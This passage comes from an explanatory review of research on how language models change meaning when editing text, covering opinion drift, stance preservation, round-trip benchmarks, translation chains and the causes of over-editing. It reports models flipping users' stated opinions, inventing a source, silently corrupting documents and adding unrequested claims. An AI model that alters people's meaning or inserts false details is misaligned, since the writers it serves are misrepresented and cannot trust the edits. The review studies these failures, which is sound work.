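2. For a new post, they calculate its similarity to the supporting average (a) and to the opposing average (b).
3. They convert the two similarities into a score, where t is a setting fitted to labelled posts: score = e^(a/t) / (e^(a/t) + e^(b/t)).
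4. They repeat this with five embedding models and take a weighted average, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

A post that is equally similar to both averages scores 0.5. The bias of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's. In one example, a feminist wrote that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this to say that advocating equality "makes me unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of 0.261.

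For each model and topic, the researchers estimated the average bias from up to 200 supporting and 200 opposing posts. Gemma 3 12B, the model they examine most closely, made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. The other models mostly showed similar patterns, although some of their biases were too small to distinguish from zero. In a second task, models drafted posts from single-sentence arguments on eight topics. The results were similar and included a bias in favour of gun control.

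The researchers also asked the models for their opinion on each topic, but the answers were a poor predictor of how the models edited. Across the combinations of model and topic, the correlation between stated opinion and bias was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about 17% of the variation in bias (0.41 squared). Atheism is a clear exception to the correlation, because the models spoke favourably of it but their edits tended to move posts against it.

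Another possible explanation is that models make posts sound more positive about whatever they discuss, since Gemma's edits favoured Trump as well as Clinton. The study didn't test this.

#### Posts that changed sides

The main estimates leave out every edited post whose score crossed 0.5, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their opinion. This is reasonable for a study of what people might post, but it removes the most serious cases of drift. The paper reports them separately. These are the percentages of edited posts that the scoring method placed on the other side:

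| Model | Feminism: against to for | Feminism: for to against | Abortion: against to for | Atheism: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 1.2 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.7 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The models flipped the stance of posts against feminism far more often than that of posts for it. GPT-5.6 Luna did better than most of the open-weight models but still flipped almost a fifth of the posts against feminism. The larger Llama flipped fewer posts than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen flipped more than the smaller Qwen.

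Some edits indisputably reversed the writer's position. Llama 3.1 8B edited a post tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" and returned one tagged "#ProChoice". Another user asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3-32B turned the question into praise for her experience, and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. Ministral 3 8B turned a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged "#climatechangehoax", into an earnest call for climate action and made up "new research" as the source.

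#### What the opinion score measures

Other changes in the score are weak evidence of a change in opinion. One user joked about being scared of becoming a vicar because so many people kept asking about it. Gemma 3 27B made the post chattier and added "Send prayers". The score for atheism fell from 0.231 to 0.061, although neither version contains an opinion on atheism.

The score is the classifier's confidence that a post supports the topic, not the strength of the opinion, so a clearer post can get a more extreme score without expressing a stronger view. This effect should largely cancel out when supporting and opposing posts both become clearer, but not if polished posts resemble one side in tone. For example, warm, uplifting prose may resemble religious posts more than atheist ones, which could explain some of the apparent bias against atheism.

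The classifier correctly labelled 86.6% of the human posts in the Twitter dataset, and 81.6% of those on feminism. Nobody checked its accuracy on the edited posts, so some of the flips in the table are probably errors. However, when the researchers told Gemma to take a more conservative viewpoint, its bias in favour of abortion shrank and eventually reversed, which is evidence that the score reflects opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with human readers.

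#### Spreading through a network

The paper also models what could happen if many people on a social network used the same editor. Each person's opinion is a mixture of the one they started with and the edited opinions of the people they follow. In the simplest version, the population's average opinion shifts by the average bias of a single round of editing, multiplied by:

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

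Here s is the weight people give to their starting opinion, and m is the weight the editor gives to the writer's opinion. With s = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the final shift is almost three times the initial bias. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, 60% of whom used Gemma, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. Both results follow from the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured this effect on a real platform, and real users can reject an edit they disagree with.

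### Writing from an assigned opinion

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an opinion survives being written down and then read by a model. It used no human text. A model received a zero-shot prompt with a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". It wrote an argument of up to 100 words. A second call to the same model then read the argument and chose one of the five stances.

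The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions. They put the results in a transition matrix, a table with a row for each assigned stance and a column for each stance that the second call chose. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that stance i comes out as stance j. A perfect system would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal:

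preservation rate = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5

None of the nine models reached 0.7, and random guessing would score 0.2. GPT-4.1 was the best at 0.686, GPT-3.5 Turbo the worst at 0.438, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.593. Here is what happened to each stance with GPT-5.4, in percent:

| Assigned stance | Kept | Became stronger | Changed sides | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6 | not possible | 0.2 | 0.2 |
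| Agree | 14.7 | 77.7 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Neutral | 70.3 | not applicable | not applicable | 29.7 |
| Disagree | 13.6 | 86.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2 | not possible | 1.1 | 0.8 |

(For the neutral stance, "other change" means that the argument came out as taking a side.)

When the models fail to preserve an opinion, they usually change only how strongly it is expressed. If "agree" and "agree strongly" count as the same opinion, and likewise for disagreement, GPT-5.4's preservation rate rises from 59% to about 92% and GPT-4.1's from 69% to about 95%. Intensity still matters, since someone with mild reservations may not want to sound strongly opposed. But the 59% rate alone could suggest that GPT-5.4 reverses opinions far more often than it does.

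Some of the drift also comes from GPT-5.4 misreading arguments. Nine people read 100 of its arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the model's task was to disagree, the readers recognised ordinary disagreement in all 20 arguments, but GPT-5.4 read all of them as strong disagreement. When its task was to agree, the readers thought that all 20 arguments disagreed, so that error was in the writing.

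The proposition is unusual. GPT-5.4 changed sides on it every time it had to agree, compared with 7.6% of the time across all propositions. Liu and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory, but it does show that a model's reading of an opinion can exaggerate how much the text has drifted, which also matters when an LLM judge grades edits.

### Changed meaning or changed style?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, work since published in Nature Human Behaviour. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish thousands of texts, including Reddit stories, scientific abstracts and personal essays, using neutral prompts such as a request to rephrase. They found that the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and conclude that the models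 retained the core content.

Editing by language models usually made the writing styles less varied. The researchers combined several features of each text into a score for the complexity of its writing and measured how much that score varied between texts. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, the variance fell by about half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Most other combinations of model, prompt and dataset showed smaller declines. The variance rose in one case, when Llama edited the grammar of scientific abstracts.

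These results and those from the study of student essays can both be correct, although they appear to conflict because both compare embeddings before and after editing. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models moved the essays further than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, and took this as evidence of changed meaning. But a model that makes every essay a little more formal can leave each one very similar to its original while moving the whole collection in one direction.

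Neither measurement is enough to tell whether the claims changed. An embedding reflects a text's topic, tone and vocabulary as well as its claims. The charts of the student essays also reduce each embedding to the two dimensions in which the texts differ most. If the models' edits share a style, those two dimensions may mainly reflect that style.

The essay about the car accident suggests that the embedding distances partly measure rewording. In revising it, the student added an explicit case against self-driving cars, with new arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. This wasn't drift, because the student was entitled to change the argument. GPT-5 mini's minimal edit reworded almost everything but kept most of the original arguments. The student changed the content more, yet on average the students' revisions moved the embeddings less than the models' edits did.

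The 0.95 threshold has the opposite weakness. It is hard to interpret without knowing how pairs with a changed meaning would score, although Sourati and colleagues considered a control group unnecessary because they compared each text with its own original. Swapping "perks" and "cons", for example, reverses a comparison while keeping every word, so the similarity could easily stay very high.

Other results in the same paper cast some doubt on the claim that only the style changed. The researchers trained classifiers to predict facts about the writers from the original texts, then applied them to the rewrites. For political affiliation, the F1 score (out of 1) fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where chance would be 0.49. After rewriting, the classifiers labelled more writers as Democrats, including some Republicans. Tone and word choice could explain this, but political vocabulary often carries a claim.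 For example, calling a tax a "death tax" instead of an "estate tax" changes both the style and the position.

### Small models and few topics

The student essays are all about self-driving cars, and the three models that edited them are smaller, cheaper ones. If the models tend to favour new technology, that would affect every essay but might not matter in a cover letter. The posts cover more topics, but they are short, about ten years old and often sarcastic or insulting, which makes them unusually hard to improve without changing what they convey. The rewrites that seemed to keep their content came from models that are now several generations old.

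The studies also focus on opinions. Much everyday editing involves emails, reports and applications, where the writer may not take a side on anything controversial. Editing can still remove a qualifier or add a false detail in these texts, but a measure of opinion wouldn't detect either change.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent model in any of the four studies, flipped fewer posts on feminism and abortion than most of the other models. This is only limited reassurance. The model was explicitly told to keep the meaning, which many users would not think to ask for, and none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

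None of the four studies had people systematically check edited texts against the originals and count the claims that had changed, which is the most useful evidence still missing. Such a study would need several readers per text, since people often disagree about whether a small edit changes the meaning. It could also ask the writers whether the meaning had changed, since they know best what they meant.

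## Do errors build up when a text is rewritten many times?

Errors build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly, though more slowly than the first few edits suggest. In the largest test, the best model kept about 97% of the content after two edits and 81% after twenty. Small models that translated texts back and forth between languages sometimes lost nearly all the original facts. Repeated paraphrasing often settles into a few wordings, but these can still differ in meaning from the original.

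### The round-trip test

In a round-trip test, a model edits a document and then, in a new session, undoes the edit. A perfect model would return the original, so researchers can score the result against the original instead of a human reference.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, introduced DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft benchmark that covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, recipes and sheet music. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and each prompt also contains related files that the model doesn't need. The 19 models, prompted zero-shot, made ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits counting the reversals. These are some of the scores, where 100 means that all the content survived:

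| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but differed by 16 points after ten, so a short test is a poor guide to longer work.

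Most of the damage came from a few large errors. In 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, no single round trip lowered the score by ten points or more. In the other 38%, drops of that size added up to about 50 points per run, judging by the published averages. A user would therefore usually get back a nearly intact document, but sometimes a badly damaged one.

The better models' errors are also harder to notice. Most of GPT-4o's losses were missing content. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three quarters of the loss was content that was present but wrong.

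### Why the losses slow down

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2% in its first round trip. If it had lost the same share every time, it would have kept 72% after ten:

0.968^10 ≈ 0.72

It actually kept 80.9%. The same calculation gives 56% for GPT-5.4, which kept 71.5%. So on average, later round trips did less damage than the first.

One reason is that the benchmark has about seven tasks for each set of documents, so most runs return to old tasks before the tenth round trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 82.2 over the first seven round trips, then by only 1.3 points, to 80.9, over the last three. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating one task ten times, but 66.9 after rotating through different tasks. Repeating a task seems to do little further damage, while a new task brings new errors. The score of 80.9 may therefore be too optimistic for someone whose requests vary more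 than the benchmark's tasks.

Averaging over different documents can also make the losses appear to slow. Suppose half of the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 6.4% per round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is 3.2%. At that rate, the documents would keep 72% after ten round trips, but they actually keep 76% on average, even though the loss rate within each half stays the same.

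The decline continues in longer runs. GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 after 50 round trips, with the same tasks repeated many times. A constant loss of 5.7% per round trip would have left about 5%.

### Code, prose, length and tools

Python was the only kind of document that most models could edit safely. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level for 11 of the 52 kinds of document.

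Prose generally fared worse than code, but the average difference was modest. After one round trip, GPT-5.2 scored 97.3 on science and engineering files, 95.6 on code and configuration files, 94.4 on creative and media files, and 89.9 on everyday documents. Documents with repeated patterns and many numbers were preserved best, so code's advantage may come from its regular structure. These comparisons are rough because each kind of document has its own scoring rules.

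Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on versions of the same five documents at different lengths, and scores fell more for the longer versions. After 20 edits, the model scored 91.4 at 1,000 tokens and 59.9 at 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Laban and colleagues write that the effect "snowballs", but the loss per 1,000 tokens grew fivefold over ten times as many round trips, which is slower than steady accumulation.

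Four GPT models scored on average 6 points lower with tools that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code than without tools. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools did not include a simple command for replacing one passage, and the models often wrote out whole files again, so this was a weak test of local editing. In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test and caution that their setup was simpler than commercial systems, which can check the work between steps.

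The newest model tested dates from March 2026. Scores for GPT models rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, with 16 months between the tested versions, so later models probably lose less.

### 800 grams of butter

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document, because general measures of similarity can miss serious errors. For example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe ruins the dish but replaces only one character, fewer than the harmless change from 200 g to 0.2 kg.

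The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares each part with the original. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%.

The researchers tested whether simpler scores could replace their own on 9,851 restored documents. GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge, had the highest correlation with their score, at 0.63. Among the roughly half of documents whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation fell to 0.47, so its judgments explained about 22% of the variance. BERTScore's correlation on these documents was only 0.28, but it was limited to the first 512 tokens of each.

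According to the paper's main text, general measures explain at most 25% of the variance, but the text omits that this applies only to the harder half of the sample. On the full sample, GPT-5.4's judgments explained about 40%.

The low correlations also don't prove that the judge was wrong when it disagreed with the programs. The researchers tested the programs by deleting parts of documents and looking through failures, but they don't report a comparison with independent human ratings. If a recipe has ten ingredients that count equally, one wrong quantity can lower the score by at most 4 points out of 100, but a person judging the finished dish might take off more.

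### What a round trip can miss

Translation researchers have argued for two decades about round trips, in which a text is translated into another language and back. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark that uses round trips, acknowledges the standard objection that a bad translation can still reproduce the original text if the errors in the two directions cancel out, while a good one can go wrong on the way back. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated machine manuals, gives the example of "tit for tat", an idiom that was translated badly but came back perfectly.

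Early studies also found almost no correlation between the BLEU scores of translations and those of round trips. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) attributes this to BLEU, since a 2010 study with human ratings found a positive correlation. According to *INVAR-Agri*, scores based on meaning work well for comparing whole systems but remain weak for single sentences. Round trips are therefore more useful for ranking models than for checking one important document.

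Back-translations can also give people false confidence. *INVAR-Agri* cites a study of 52 people in which seeing a back-translation made them more confident but did not improve their translations. In another study it cites, however, back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

Like entailment scores, editing tests give an unchanged copy a perfect score. Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check whether the models had attempted the task in 12,409 editing steps. GPT-5.4 classified 94% of the steps as at least partly attempted, and 17% as only partly attempted. An incomplete edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

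The method also excludes many ordinary rewriting tasks, such as summarising and simplifying, because they remove information that no instruction can reliably restore. DELEGATE-52 sometimes avoids this problem by having the model keep a record, such as a list of the sections in their original order. The benchmark mainly tests whether models can reorganise a document without damaging it. Repeated translation and paraphrasing are closer to how people rewrite prose.

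### From a lorry to a bus

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used zero-shot prompts to have small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 450 short passages of news, book summaries and film scripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each version against the original claim by claim, but did not look for missing claims.

In one news story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two rounds, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, the car's value had become a $50,000 fine, which a bus had received. After 50, the $50,000 was compensation for the bus, and the story included an explosion.

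Facts survived best when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and worst when it was Thai. The paper measures how quickly facts are lost with "average gradients", such as −0.004 for French and −0.018 for Thai with Llama on news. These can't be average losses per round, because a score that starts at 1 can't lose more than 0.01 per round on average over 100 rounds. They can still be used to rank the languages.

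The hardest chain used two models and passed the text through four other languages in each round. The original supported only 5.4% of the claims in the rewritten text after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. The score levelled off because it was already close to zero.

Repeated rephrasing also caused drift, even with a prompt to preserve the full meaning. On 30 news articles, factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds.

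Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, made a large difference. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised. At a temperature of 1, they kept getting worse. This makes sense because a model without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so once a round leaves a text unchanged, every later round will too.

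Stricter prompts also helped Llama, which preserved more when told not to add, omit or modify any details than when simply asked to translate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may make such chains look more stable than they otherwise would. The translation study tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its results are better evidence of what affects drift than of how much today's best models drift.

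### Does the wording settle?

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row, apparently zero-shot. The models tended to alternate between two wordings, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The researchers measured this by averaging the edit distance between these pairs of paraphrases, scaled from 0 to 1, and subtracting the average from 1. An exact two-step cycle would score 1, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

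In one example, GPT-4o mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about how the filibuster stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By round seven, the phrase had become "dominating the minority". Round eight changed "dominating" to "overpowering" and round nine changed it back, but both kept "the minority". A stable cycle can preserve an early change just as it can preserve the original meaning.

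The cycle persisted when the researchers switched prompts or models between rounds, and it also appeared when models polished or translated text. A higher temperature made the texts vary more. The researchers generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one, which probably helped the texts settle into the cycle.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at tone and style over 50 rounds. Six models, prompted zero-shot, had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers started from 20 human texts and fitted a line for each property, such as toxicity or length:

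final value = I + s × starting value

If s is 0, all texts end up with the same value, I, wherever they started, and if s is 1, their initial differences remain. The pull towards a common value was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger with more open-ended instructions. These measures show how a small bias can accumulate, as in the simulations of opinions spreading through a social network. They don't show whether a text's claims changed.

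### Small steps, large changes

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned to make arguments more appropriate revised them for 11 rounds. Each edit stayed close in meaning to the text it replaced, but together the edits changed the meaning of the argument. Checking each version only against the previous one can miss this change, so each version also needs to be compared with the original.

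Revision can also damage parts of a text that nobody asked to change. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested AI agents that research a topic, write a report and then revise it after feedback. Even when the feedback named a specific missing point, all but one agent covered less of the required content afterwards. They lost an average of 31% of their earlier coverage after feedback on content, though new material made up for some of it. They lost 21% even when the feedback concerned only the format.

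## Why do models drift, and what reduces it?

Researchers have proposed several causes of drift and over-editing, but few experiments isolate any of them. The best-supported cause is chance, since some unwanted edits disappear when a model corrects the same sentence several times and a program keeps only the edits that recur. Models may also drift because they learned from finished texts or because their training rewards polish, but this is still conjecture. Several remedies reduce over-editing whatever its cause, but many of them also make the model leave real errors uncorrected. Few of the studies check whether the meaning stayed the same.

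| Proposed cause | What researchers tried | Does this isolate the cause? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn from finished texts | Training on revisions | No | Data collection, possibly longer outputs |
| Training favours polished text | Adding examples that need no edit | No, but it controls how much models edit | Missed errors |
| One reward stands for several aims | Separate rewards | Partly | Extra reward models, more editing |
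| Features of style go together | Penalising unrequested changes | No | Heavier rewriting |
| Word choice is partly random | Keeping only edits that recur | Yes, for some excess edits | Several outputs per text, missed errors |
| Models write out the whole text again | Making separate edits | Partly | Contradictions with the unedited text |

### Finished texts and revisions

Language models are trained mostly on finished texts and rarely on drafts paired with their revisions. Shu and colleagues suggest that this might make rewriting hard, so they trained RewriteLM on revisions. They collected 18,196 pairs of passages from before and after an edit on Wikipedia, which keeps old versions of its articles and editors' comments describing their changes. They fine-tuned a small model on comments that already read like instructions, such as "make the text easier to read", and then used it to write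 a detailed instruction for every pair. Larger models generated the other 6,188 training examples.

Wikipedia editors often add or remove facts, so a model trained on their edits could learn to do the same. To prevent this, the researchers ran an entailment classifier in both directions on each pair of original and revised text. If the revised text contained an unsupported claim that a simple rule could delete, they deleted it and kept the pair. They discarded the other flagged pairs and those in which the text had hardly changed.

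For reinforcement learning, they also needed examples of good and bad rewrites. Instead of asking people, they used a score of 1 or 0. An output scores 0 if any of these is true:

| Measure | Fails if |
|---|---|
| Edit ratio | Below 1.2 |
| Entailment from source to output | Below 0.7 |
| Entailment from output to source | Below 0.7 |
| Length, if the task is to shorten | Above 0.6 times the source |
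| Length, if the task is to elaborate | Below 2 times the source |

The first threshold, 1.2, can't be right if the edit ratio has its usual meaning. Turning one text into another never takes more word edits than the longer text has words, so an output no longer than its source has a ratio of at most 1 and would always fail. Both the preprint and Shu and colleagues' published version give 1.2, but 0.12 would fit better with the ratios they report for their models, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

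The length rule for shortening is also stricter than human practice. The human-written shortenings in their test set average 0.8 times the length of the source, so a typical one would fail the rule.

Reinforcement learning with a general reward model alone raised the fine-tuned model's two entailment scores by only 0.01 and 0.02. Adding the pass-or-fail examples raised them by another 0.02 and 0.06, a modest improvement in entailment, which the pass-or-fail score itself rewards. The outputs also became longer. A rule that demands many edits may have encouraged this, because a model can satisfy it by keeping the source and adding restatements.

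None of this tests whether learning from finished texts causes drift. A proper test would compare training on revisions with training on the same amount of finished text. General instruction tuning, which doesn't focus on revisions, closed most of the gap in the same study, so a lack of revisions is unlikely to be the main cause.

### A preference for polish

Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection to two stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to produce probable text, and instruction tuning gives it more freedom in how it responds, so it tends to return something more fluent than the task requires. They did not test this explanation, but they did test two remedies on Gemma 2 9B.

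The first change was to add examples that need no edit. For a training pair such as "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat", the researchers added a second pair with the correct sentence on both sides. This lowered the share of examples containing an error from about two thirds to 40%.

The second remedy changed the order of training. In the last stage, the model first saw only sentences with errors and then only correct ones. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights, determined how cautious the model became. These are the results on the BEA-2019 development set, converted into edits for every 100 edits in the references:

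| Training | Matching edits | Other edits | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 59 | 38 | 60.3 |
| The usual mixture | 57 | 26 | 66.2 |
| Extra examples that need no edit | 53 | 21 | 66.9 |
| Correct sentences last, best learning rate | 50 | 18 | 67.2 |
| Correct sentences last, higher learning rate | 32 | 9 | 60.9 |

(The last two rows also include extra no-edit examples, but only in the first of the two training sets.)

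From the first row to the fourth, edits that matched the human correctors' fell by 15%, while other edits fell by half. Most people would accept that tradeoff. But training can easily go too far. In the last row, the learning rate is only two thirds higher, yet the model misses two thirds of the edits that the human correctors made. Without the extra no-edit examples, it misses three quarters.

These results show that a model learns how often to edit from its training examples. They don't show why it edited too much before this training. The explanation has some indirect support, because older correction models, which researchers trained from scratch, edited too little. Developers often removed correct sentences from those models' training data so that the models would find more errors.

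#### Repairing code

The programming study by Zhu and colleagues points to a similar habit. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. In one case, a one-line repair was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly extra checks that no test required.

The models worked zero-shot, from either a plain request to fix the function or one that also asked them to keep as much of the original code as possible. The added request lowered the average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 (on a scale where 1 would mean changing everything) and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Each bug needed only a tiny repair, so a model could edit much less and still fix it. In grammar correction, by contrast, stricter prompts made models miss errors.

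More capable models did not reliably make fewer unnecessary edits. Among coding models from the Qwen2.5 family, excess editing rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Reasoning before answering helped some models and hurt others. The type of bug that models repaired most often also produced the most excess editing, so over-editing was not a sign that the bug was hard. This suggests that models over-edit because they try to improve code by default, not because they can't make a small change.

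Fine-tuning on examples of small repairs worked less well on types of bug missing from the training data. Reinforcement learning generalized better, with excess editing of only 0.050 on unfamiliar bugs. Whether the same is true of prose is unknown.

#### Does preference training make it worse?

Developers often train chatbots on judgments of which of two answers is better. If the judges prefer longer or more polished answers, the training could teach models to over-edit.

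RewriteLM (2023) provides one small test of how preference training affects rewrites. Training with the general reward model, which had learned from preferences about many kinds of text, raised the edit ratio only from 0.25 to 0.27, and neither entailment score fell. Preference training therefore changed little here, but the model had already been fine-tuned on rewriting, and today's chatbots receive much more preference training. A better test would compare the same model's rewrites before and after that heavier training.

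### One reward for several aims

A single pass-or-fail score can't tell a model which aim it missed. Li and colleagues therefore split the reward for Dr Genré into three parts. Agreement measures whether the output follows the instruction, coherence whether it is consistent with itself, and conciseness how little the model edited. They trained two reward models on the judgments of a larger model to score agreement and coherence, and calculated conciseness from the edit distance. The total is a weighted sum:

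reward = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × coherence + w₃ × conciseness

The weights depend on the task. The last two columns show the edit ratio before and after reinforcement learning:

| Task | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | 8/16 | 6/16 | 2/16 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Changing the style | 3/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| Revising emails | 9/16 | 5/16 | 2/16 | 0.104 | 0.124 |

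The model edited more after training on all three tasks, even though part of the reward was for editing less. The small weight on conciseness probably explains this. Suppose a cheerful extra sentence in the email task raises agreement by 0.2 and lowers conciseness by 0.2. The reward rises by 9/16 × 0.2 − 2/16 × 0.2, or about 0.09, so the model learns to add the sentence.

However, the weights do not reliably control how much a model edits. Li and colleagues also trained a version with the same weights for every task, including 5/16 for conciseness. It edited less than the other version when changing the style (0.120) but about twice as much when correcting facts (0.058), where the weights should also have led it to edit less. The coherence weights also differed, which may have affected the results.

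More importantly, none of the three rewards directly measures whether the output keeps the source's meaning. The coherence model scores only the output, so a fluent text with an invented claim can score well. The conciseness reward protects meaning indirectly by discouraging edits, but dropping a "not" counts as a very small edit.

#### Is added enthusiasm drift?

One of the paper's examples is an email congratulating a team on a project launch. The user calls it "a bit dry" and asks for enthusiastic phrases such as "We nailed it!" The user also wants it to highlight achievements such as beating a target by 15% and landing a big client contract.

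The fine-tuned model adds the suggested phrases and both achievements. After reinforcement learning, the model goes further. It calls the contract "a huge win for our team and our company", adds "We are truly unstoppable", and ends with "We're just getting started! Celebrate with me!" An LLM judge gave the first version 0.7 and the second 0.9, and praised the call to celebrate.

Most of this isn't drift, because the user asked for enthusiasm and supplied the achievements. Few readers would take "We are truly unstoppable" literally. But the user didn't call the contract "a huge win for our company", and some of the team could take "Celebrate with me!" as an invitation to an event. If the user had only asked for grammar fixes, all of these additions would be drift.

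The example also shows how a judge can reward polish. This judge only evaluated the finished model, but a reward model that scored outputs similarly would train a model to embellish. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often judges reward polish.

### Unrequested side effects

A model can also change features of a text that the instruction didn't mention. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this for four features that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They put each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every text is a point in a four-dimensional space and every request is an arrow from the source towards a target. Their measure of side effects is:

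side effects = distance moved at right angles to the arrow / total distance moved

Suppose a user asks a model only to make a text 0.3 harder to read. The model does this but also makes the text 0.4 more formal. The total distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the ratio of side effects to total distance is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Chang and colleagues prompted the models zero-shot with 2,048 combinations of source text and request. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest side effects in its family, but its median side-effect score was still 0.72. When asked to make a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal as well. It was also worse at requests that went against this pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. The researchers suspect the model links the two features because they usually occur together in real texts. That is plausible, but they did not test this by training a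 model on texts without the link.

More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem. The standard prompt already told the model to change nothing beyond what was requested. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing that instruction with specific ones brought the size of the requested change closer to the target, but side effects remained severe.

The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using only difficulty and formality. Miscalibration in this table is the error in the size of the requested change, as a share of that change. Leaving the text as it was would score exactly 1:

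| Version | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 outputs, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training cut the total error by 60%, but average side effects rose slightly. (The paper's text reports a fall to 0.121, but in its table that figure belongs to the best of 128 outputs.)

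Copying explains part of this. Before training, the model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and a copy has no side effects. If the copies scored zero, the other texts averaged about 0.17, so training may have slightly reduced side effects in the texts the model rewrote.

Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects almost eliminated them, but the model then handled the requested change worse than if it had done nothing. Training therefore also needs to reward the model for doing the task.

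The improvement came with heavier rewriting, and the average BLEU score between source and output fell from 0.86 to 0.53 after training. The study doesn't measure meaning, so it doesn't show whether the extra rewriting changed the texts' claims.

### A reward for the result

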